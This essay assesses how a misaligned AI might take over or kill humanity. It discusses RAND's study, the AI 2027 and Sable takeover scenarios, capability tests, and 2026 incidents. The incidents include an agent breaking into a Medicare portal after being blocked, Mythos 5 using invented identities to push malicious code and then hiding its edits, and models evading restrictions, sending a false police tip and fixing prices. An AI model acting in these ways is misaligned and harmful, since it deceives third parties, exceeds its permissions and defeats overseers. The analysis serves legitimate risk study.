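A catastrophe that killed 1% of people would kill 83 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an AI would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, and the people left at each stage would tend to be the most remote or the best protected. If one person in a thousand lived somewhere that a disease never reached, 8.3 million people would survive it, however lethal it was. Goedecke says that an AI able to kill almost everyone could probably "finish the job somehow", but that would mean killing these remote and protected survivors, who could number in the millions.

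The 830,000 survivors might not recover. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have 100 left, with no hospital and no one delivering food. The report accepts that a population that small might not survive the next natural disaster, and that a capable attacker might use several methods together. These are good reasons to treat its conclusion about pathogens as unsettled.

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet and better pandemic surveillance. Each would reduce the means available to a hostile AI and would be worth having even if no such AI ever existed. He opposes shutting AI development down because, he says, people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about what people value, which the study's findings about extinction neither support nor contradict.

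### An AI in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply the following month. The Observatory objected that RAND had given no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three kinds of threat, and that three people's guesses about the plans of something much smarter than them deserved little confidence.

The Observatory's more interesting objection is that RAND looked at events in the wrong order. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everybody. The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that were its goal.

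This removes several of RAND's difficulties. A ruling AI would no longer have to hide, and it could keep its human maintainers at work until robots were ready to replace them. Isolated communities, which are hard to reach during an emergency, would be much easier to find over 50 years. The survivor arithmetic is based on an attack that people are trying to escape, so it is a poor guide to what a secure government could do to its subjects.

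But Rotterdam is an awkward example for an AI without a body. The Dutch army surrendered because German troops and tanks were already in the country and the Germans had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. A small number of deaths was enough because a very large force backed the threat. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or break into banks and hire whoever it needed, all familiar from the acquisition account. Its reply makes the last stage of the argument, from control to extinction, much easier to believe, but it adds little support for the stage most critics doubt, which is how an AI would gain control.

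### How the AI wins in *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed example of an AI that waits. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is misaligned by September 2027. The company's researchers find evidence of this, and someone leaks it to the press. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the model because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

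Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and generals, and AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 still has hardly any machinery of its own. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones where they waive regulations and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs come for the high pay and build the factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and smart glasses.

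In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them, and the successor secretly serves the AIs' interests. People live in luxury for a while. The robot economy spreads until people are in its way, and in mid-2030 the successor kills them.

In AI 2027, people finance and build almost all of the AI's physical means, and the process takes a little under three years from the discovery of Agent-4's misalignment. This is the handover account with a deceptive AI added. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to persuade anyone of anything, and says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario is therefore much less vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman persuasion.

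It also means that the plot relies heavily on what people decide. The committee has to ignore a warning, the generals have to give up direct control of weapons, and Beijing has to make the same mistakes as Washington. "AI 2027" acknowledges this with an alternative "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the committee's vote and leaves people in charge. It also concedes that people could probably still have switched Agent-5 off in December 2027 if it had attempted an open coup.

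By the time of the killing, all of RAND's requirements have been met, and the AI has held undisputed power for at least a year. A reader who finds the story's last paragraph far-fetched could delete it, and the story would still describe humans permanently losing control.

### How Sable wins

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, gets much less willing help. Kraus (2025) summarises the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and national security site Lawfare. Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. It then improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

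Sable gets its first resources by stealing and hacking, and much of the help people give it is unintentional. Hundreds of companies adopt the model without asking many questions, and intelligence agencies that notice its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Its decisive advantage comes from an invention, so the scenario is subject to the same uncertainty as nanotechnology. *AI 2027* relies on very well-managed ordinary factories and a great deal of political folly, and requires no such breakthrough before its AI has won.

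The two stories have different weak steps in the chain calculation, which somewhat helps the case that the danger is real. An argument that microscopic factories can't work would defeat the Sable story but barely affect the Agent-5 story, while a law that kept AI out of military command would do more to stop Agent-5 than Sable. Both stories depend on people failing to stop the AI while they still can.

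### How much of the detail is physical

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) uses *AI 2027* as his main example of what is wrong with extinction scenarios. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, always assumed that superintelligence was possible, but he complains that these scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then deal with the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks they treat the physical world as a computer to be hacked. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught.

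He is right about the proportions of *AI 2027*, which follows the inner workings of its models month by month, with estimates of how many copies are running and how fast they think, but describes the killing in only a sentence or two. There is a good reason to keep that description short, but it doesn't apply to shipping, mining and construction, which the scenario could cover in any amount of detail.

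They do describe some of it. A boxed section discusses how fast a robot economy could double, starting from the conversion of car factories to war production in the 1940s. Their AI also has two years and the enthusiastic help of two governments to copy the world's supply chains. Kaveh's point about detection is weaker here than against Sable, because by 2030 the AI controls the institutions that might have caught it.

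He has the stronger case on the numbers. By the end of 2028, the factories in the story make a million robots a month. That is about 20 times the rate at which real factories installed robots in 2025, and somewhat above the highest rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids two years later. If production then doubled every year, the factories would add only about 20 million robots by early 2030, or one for every 400 people. If it doubled every three months, they would add about 100 million. The story includes other machines, but it is hard to see how that many robots could fill the economic zones and "large parts of the ocean" by then.

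The authors say the doubling time would be shorter than a year and suggest it might eventually fall to weeks, as it does for some insects, or even hours, though they admit this is hard to predict. The last 18 months of the story therefore depend on technology far beyond car factories, and a delay in that technology would delay the ending. A ten-year delay would not save anyone if people had already lost control in 2028. The possibility of delay therefore supports the first half of Kaveh's title, about 2030, much better than "probably ever".

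Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster doesn't settle this, because his successes are in predicting software, chips and policy, and the forecasts about robots and factories in *AI 2027* haven't been tested yet. In an earlier scenario, from August 2021, he correctly predicted AI models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The timetable for AI research in *AI 2027* is also holding up. In the scenario, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, and Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected one sometime in 2027.

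### Whether anyone fights back

Kraus objects that Sable meets no serious defence. Its maker does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. He sees each obstacle Sable faces as a chance to stop it that the characters waste. Researchers could have stopped when the model began to think in a language they couldn't interpret. Better security could have prevented the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and laboratories could have protected themselves too. Cheaper AI models could have checked everything Sable wrote for signs of a plot.

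This is a fair criticism of the story as evidence. An author decides how hard the obstacles are, so a fictional AI getting past them can't show that a real one would. A story in which competent defenders tried everything on Kraus's list and still lost would better support the fourth premise, that an AI could act faster or more secretly than people can respond.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of this in the online supplement to their book. One suggestion they address is that billions of other AI systems might help defend people. They reply that nobody would know how to keep those systems on our side, and that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave us out. Kraus points out that people wouldn't need to align every AI perfectly, only well enough to prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares also address the suggestion that frightening events would alert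 people to the danger. They reply that "[h]umanity isn’t great at responding to shocks," a claim that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Kraus thought it implausible that a world with AI at that level would be so careless. A proof produced with AI has since settled the hypothesis, in November 2026. Companies now test their models, and laws such as Europe's AI Act exist, so the real world is better defended than the one in the book.

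It is less well defended than Kraus might have hoped. In the anniversary essay *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that agents at OpenAI began escaping onto the internet in May and attacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave its first public account, a partial one, at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the incidents had been much worse than it had implied. People did identify the intruder as an AI, which nobody does in Sable's story. But an AI that could do serious harm within three months would have had time to do it before the public knew.

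In *AI 2027*, a single company, OpenBrain, dominates the American race. The AI Futures Project revised this assumption about opposition in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, on the grounds that the real race looked more like that at the start of 2026. The project's tabletop exercises come closer to answering Kraus's objection than either published story does, because the people playing governments and companies can try to stop the AI. A player can decide to cut the power to a data centre, but someone in the exercise still has to decide whether that works.

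## Controlled tests of current models

Researchers can measure the result of a controlled test, whereas in a tabletop exercise people decide whether the AI's plan works. Researchers have tested AI models on several parts of the disputed step: laboratory work, controlling robots, earning money, persuading people and breaking into the systems that run industrial plants.

### Laboratory work

If thinking can't replace experiment, an AI has to either produce designs that work after a few tries or find people to carry out many tries for it in order to invent something.

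OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, is evidence about how many tries an AI needs. OpenAI's models designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins, an early step in developing some drugs. A laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design tool, had a previously reported success rate of 19%.

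Even a 10.9% success rate would greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. If each design independently has that chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is 1 − 0.891ⁿ, or about 90% for twenty designs. Early attempts to design binding proteins had to screen tens of thousands of designs.

The models did better when they redesigned the binding parts of antibody-like proteins that already worked. Of 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound to their targets. Like AlphaFold, the models had existing examples to build on, which nobody has for molecule-sized factories. A protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a drug.

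Anthropic ran a similar study in which Claude chose where on the target to bind, operated the design software and ranked the results without human steering. But eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the company gave it about 16,000 words of instructions, existing specialised tools and up to 12,500 hours of computing on a high-end chip. A hundred such chips would do that much computing in a little over five days, so computing would not be much of an obstacle for an AI with money.

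After a protein is designed on a computer, someone still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could guide people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on a set of biology tasks without human instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

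Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

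Novices gain far more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

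The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a model from June 2026 beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four measures of biological knowledge, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Later models would probably help novices more, though the trial gives reason not to infer laboratory success from knowledge scores.

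The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an amateur working alone would have to find. But a superintelligence would have little reason to rely on amateurs. If it could pay experienced technicians, the trial would be very weak evidence of what it could get done.

### Robots

An AI that could control robots well would need fewer people to work for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models' ability to do this in November, using a simulated humanoid and ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task, kept the notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

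Results differed sharply between tasks. Every model could walk the robot to its destination, and Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. No model, not even one that can prove new theorems, got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.

Scores on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF has models control two-armed robots and attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. As with the mathematics tests, a score in this range can jump even when the skill improves steadily.

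*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the most difficult tasks on a leading real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, so an AI with money would do better to hire a person.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of these tasks, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and robot forecasts have a bad record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot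 by 2020.

Google DeepMind has had more success with software made specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's software picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the robot worked.

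Factories usually need a success rate above 96%. If the figure applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰), unless it noticed and corrected its errors. The same software did worse at less repetitive work. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports a success rate of 93% at closing a toolbox but 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous version of the software scored zero on both tasks.

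Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots are held back mostly by their AI or by their hardware. Scores on the same two-armed robots more than doubled when only the AI changed, which favours Cotra's view that AI is the main limit. But a simulated humanoid's motors don't wear out, and none of these tests measures whether a real humanoid could work for a year without a person to repair it. The results therefore don't resolve Lee's doubts about durability, which support much of the case that AI will depend on people for a long time.

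### Running a shop

An AI would need money to pay for technicians or robots. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers online and chatted with customers. When the shelves needed filling, it emailed Andon Labs, which sent someone to restock them.

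The shop lost money. Anthropic's employees talked the model into giving them discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. It told some customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it once promised to deliver goods in person.

Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. With better record-keeping tools, they ran shops in three cities and rarely lost money in a given week. But when reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tried the system in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. They also used forged company documents to overrule the AI that was supposed to supervise it. Their shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

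Andon Labs also has models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended the year with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised customers refunds that it never paid. In a version with competitors, it also arranged to fix prices.

These experiments suggest that within a year AI went from losing money in an office shop to running one competently, though people who tried could still cheat it. A sixteenfold return in a simulation should not be extrapolated very far, because one vending machine can sell only a limited number of snacks, and real suppliers and competitors have AI too. Opus 4.6 is also several generations old.

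Lacking a body hardly hindered the model in Project Vend, since it could get its shelves filled by sending an email. But Andon Labs had already agreed to do the work, and the two companies had supplied the premises, the starting money and a legal business to trade through. The experiment therefore supports the handover account. An AI acting in secret would have had to obtain all of this itself, and Project Vend did not test whether it could.

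### Persuading people

On the acquisition account, an AI has to manipulate people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would be much better at this than a person. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice about eight percentage points more often than they followed a person's, and Claude's wrong advice cost them money.

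Larger studies have measured effects on political opinion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the biggest in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, and more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little.

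Opinions about candidates are harder to shift. That same month, a study in *Nature* reported that a model arguing for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Hackenburg's team also found that each tenfold increase in the computing used for training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, gaining another ten points through size alone would take more than a millionfold increase, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that returns diminish. However, training models specifically to persuade helped more than size did, and nobody knows whether the trend with size would hold for an AI far beyond human ability.

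A hostile AI would need people to act as well as agree. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not especially effective at getting people to act, so the earlier studies may be a poor guide to how many helpers an AI could recruit.

Signing a petition takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk. All these studies measure small changes among ordinary people who had agreed to take part, whereas an AI might need a few people willing to do a lot. Average effects are poor evidence about such people. If one person in 10,000 would do something dangerous for a stranger online, an AI that approached ten million people would find a thousand of them, but any of the nearly ten million others could report it.

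### Simulated industrial networks

An AI that broke into the computers controlling power stations, water systems or factories would gain a way to cause physical harm without buying or building anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far models can get through simulated networks on their own. One network represents a company's office computers and another an industrial plant's control systems.

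In early 2026, the best publicly available models completed on average fewer than two of the seven stages of the industrial simulation. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the office network, in three of ten attempts, but it could not finish the industrial simulation. AISI reported in May that a later version of Mythos had finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts. Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But within a few months, models went from failing early in the industrial simulation to sometimes finishing it, and models released since then may well do better.

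AISI's simulations had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. Real plants have staff who can cut the connection or take over by hand, and many have mechanical safety devices that software can't override. Some plants are badly protected, however. AISI's result makes it hard to argue that AI can never reach machinery through a network, but it doesn't show how much damage an AI could do once inside or how long people would take to remove it.

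### Passing and failing

Before GPT-6.2 Astra, models had tried 143 times to spread out a T-shirt in XDOF's tests, and had failed every time. Suppose that those models had a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt. The chance of *n* failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 143 failures, it was therefore reasonable to conclude that the models succeeded less than about 2% of the time. It would have been a mistake to conclude anything about the next model, which could do it.

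Anthropic had a similar experience with a robot dog. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not work out how to connect to the robot without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that ten months later Claude Opus 4.7 completed all the tasks that human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. They add that AI is still far from solving robotics. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*, a researcher connected the laptop to the robot and approved the model's commands.

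A model may even be more capable than its failure suggests. Testers may give it poor tools or too little time, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggest. A misaligned model might also fail on purpose if it suspected that a good score would lead people to restrict it. Failures in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would be harmless, but better evidence about current AI, particularly about which jobs it would still need people to do.

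A pass is more informative than a failure, since a stronger model will probably be able to do whatever a weaker one has done. But a pass shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and in 30 of 100 simulations Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. Still, a model that passes a written test of safety or skill in physical work may fail at the work itself.

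The greatest gap in this evidence is that nobody has tested whether a model can use success at one task to obtain what it needs for the next while people are trying to stop it. The laboratory studies provided the laboratory, Project Vend provided the money, and the persuasion studies provided people who were willing to talk, all of which an AI would have to get for itself in a takeover. Success in these separate tests therefore doesn't show that a model could combine the tasks against opposition.

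Project Vend comes closest to testing the steps together, since the model had to earn money, deal with people and get goods moved. Researchers could test the disputed step more usefully by giving an AI a small budget to get a harmless object built, and paying a team to discover and stop what it was doing. If the AI succeeded, that would be evidence for the third and fourth premises, though only on a small scale. Such a test would be hard to contain because the suppliers and workers would have to be real, and a July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 had already affected people who had not agreed to take part.

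## Incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers running a controlled test supply the equipment and decide what counts as success, whereas the owners of the computers and machines in a real incident haven't agreed to take part, and some of them are trying to keep intruders out. People used software to break machinery before any AI agent could, so their attacks are the best evidence of how much physical damage code can do.

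### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged fast-spinning centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Nobody is known to have died, and Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted to it.

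The attack took years to prepare. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the programme began in 2006, and that the attackers tested their software on real centrifuges of the same type and wrecked some. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so people had to carry the software inside. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core programmers had spent about six months writing it.

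Stuxnet showed that software can damage physical machinery, which answers the simplest objection to the disputed step. It also supports the objection that thinking can't replace experiment, because some of the best-resourced attackers in the world still had to learn how to break centrifuges by breaking some themselves. The program spread to around 100,000 computers but is known to have damaged machinery only at Natanz, the plant its makers had studied. An AI trying to damage a thousand different plants could study them all at once, but it would still need whatever replicas and insiders each one required.

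On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff restored power by driving to substations and working the switches by hand, but the control systems took much longer to recover. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

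An AI that cut off electricity to every industrial country for several months would cause a catastrophe, but the Ukrainian attack was far smaller. Customers lost at most about 1.35 million hours of electricity in total. If the industrial countries have 500 million customers, a three-month blackout would deprive them of about a trillion hours, roughly 800,000 times as much. Many copies of an AI could do the months of preparation for many grids at the same time, but hundreds of thousands of engineers could drive to substations to restore power.

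### The Medicare portal

Nobody intended the AI incidents of 2026 as attacks. In June, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian government institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

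OpenAI told the agency responsible that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

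The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". They emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's response.

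The agent was searching for spending figures, and access to a statistics server gave it no control over hospitals or money. It is more worrying that when one institute kept it out, the agent looked for another way to finish the job and broke into a different agency's system.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

A month later, an AI agent tried to get strangers to act for it. AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

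In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project that anyone can use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI investigated and found no resulting harm in the real world.

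This is a small, failed version of the acquisition account, in which an AI deceives people to obtain what it lacks. Mythos 5's goal was to solve the puzzle, not to gain power. Some faulty instructions led it to conclude that it could solve the puzzle only by going outside the test, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. It had no instructions for or against deceiving people.

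One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Holden Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies of an AI would coordinate, and these agents did so unprompted. But they all had the same task, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AIs with different jobs and owners would unite against people.

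The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which they could do because the agents were running on AISI's own machines. The institute says its general security monitoring caught the traffic, since it had no monitoring for watching the evaluation as it ran. It also concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

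Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario with simulated targets to test whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's ability to recognise harm when asked is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid causing harm during a task.

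### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and that it briefed the White House on those involving government agencies.

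Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information about a killing. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

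CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The department called the delay unacceptable.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. This fits the Medicare breach and the Mythos 5 incident well, but it doesn't explain the false tip, because no restriction was in Haiku's way. Haiku filled in the form because people usually do that on such a page, and it doesn't seem to have considered who would read the result.

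The false tip nevertheless came closer to physical consequences than the Medicare breach did, because a believable tip could have sent armed officers to somebody's door. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and its message was vague, so a spam filter was enough to stop it. A more capable AI trying to misuse the police would write a better message, but detectives also get false tips from people and have ways of checking them.

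### Driverless cars

The AI agents in these incidents controlled no machine heavier than a computer. Waymo's driving software, by contrast, controls a fleet of cars that gives more than half a million rides a week. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, *Fortune* reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its cars kept running on city streets.

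Waymo's driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles. This is a good reason to let software drive, and it shows why people might give AI control of other machines without being tricked into it. But the crash rate measures how often the software makes mistakes, not what would happen if something hostile gained control of it.

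An average also may not show that many cars make the same mistake together. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about one driver makes it each day. If 1,000 cars run the same software and the mistake depends only on the software, no car makes it on most days, but about once in 1,000 days they all do. The average is one mistake a day in both cases. Real cars meet different conditions, so their mistakes would not coincide exactly, but several of Waymo's did enter the same closure.

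People noticed the problem quickly because a car on a closed freeway is easy to see, and the state could stop it because Waymo obeyed the order. The software had no aim beyond completing its journeys and did not resist. The suspension therefore shows that people can take machines back from an AI when the company that runs it cooperates and the AI does not resist. Taking them back would be much harder if the machines were doing something essential to a country, such as running its power stations.

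### Deciding what caused an outage

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

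Five big failures in a week look like more than a coincidence, but unrelated events do sometimes bunch together. Suppose that outages of this size happen independently, at an average rate of one a week. The chance of five or more in any particular week is then

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%.

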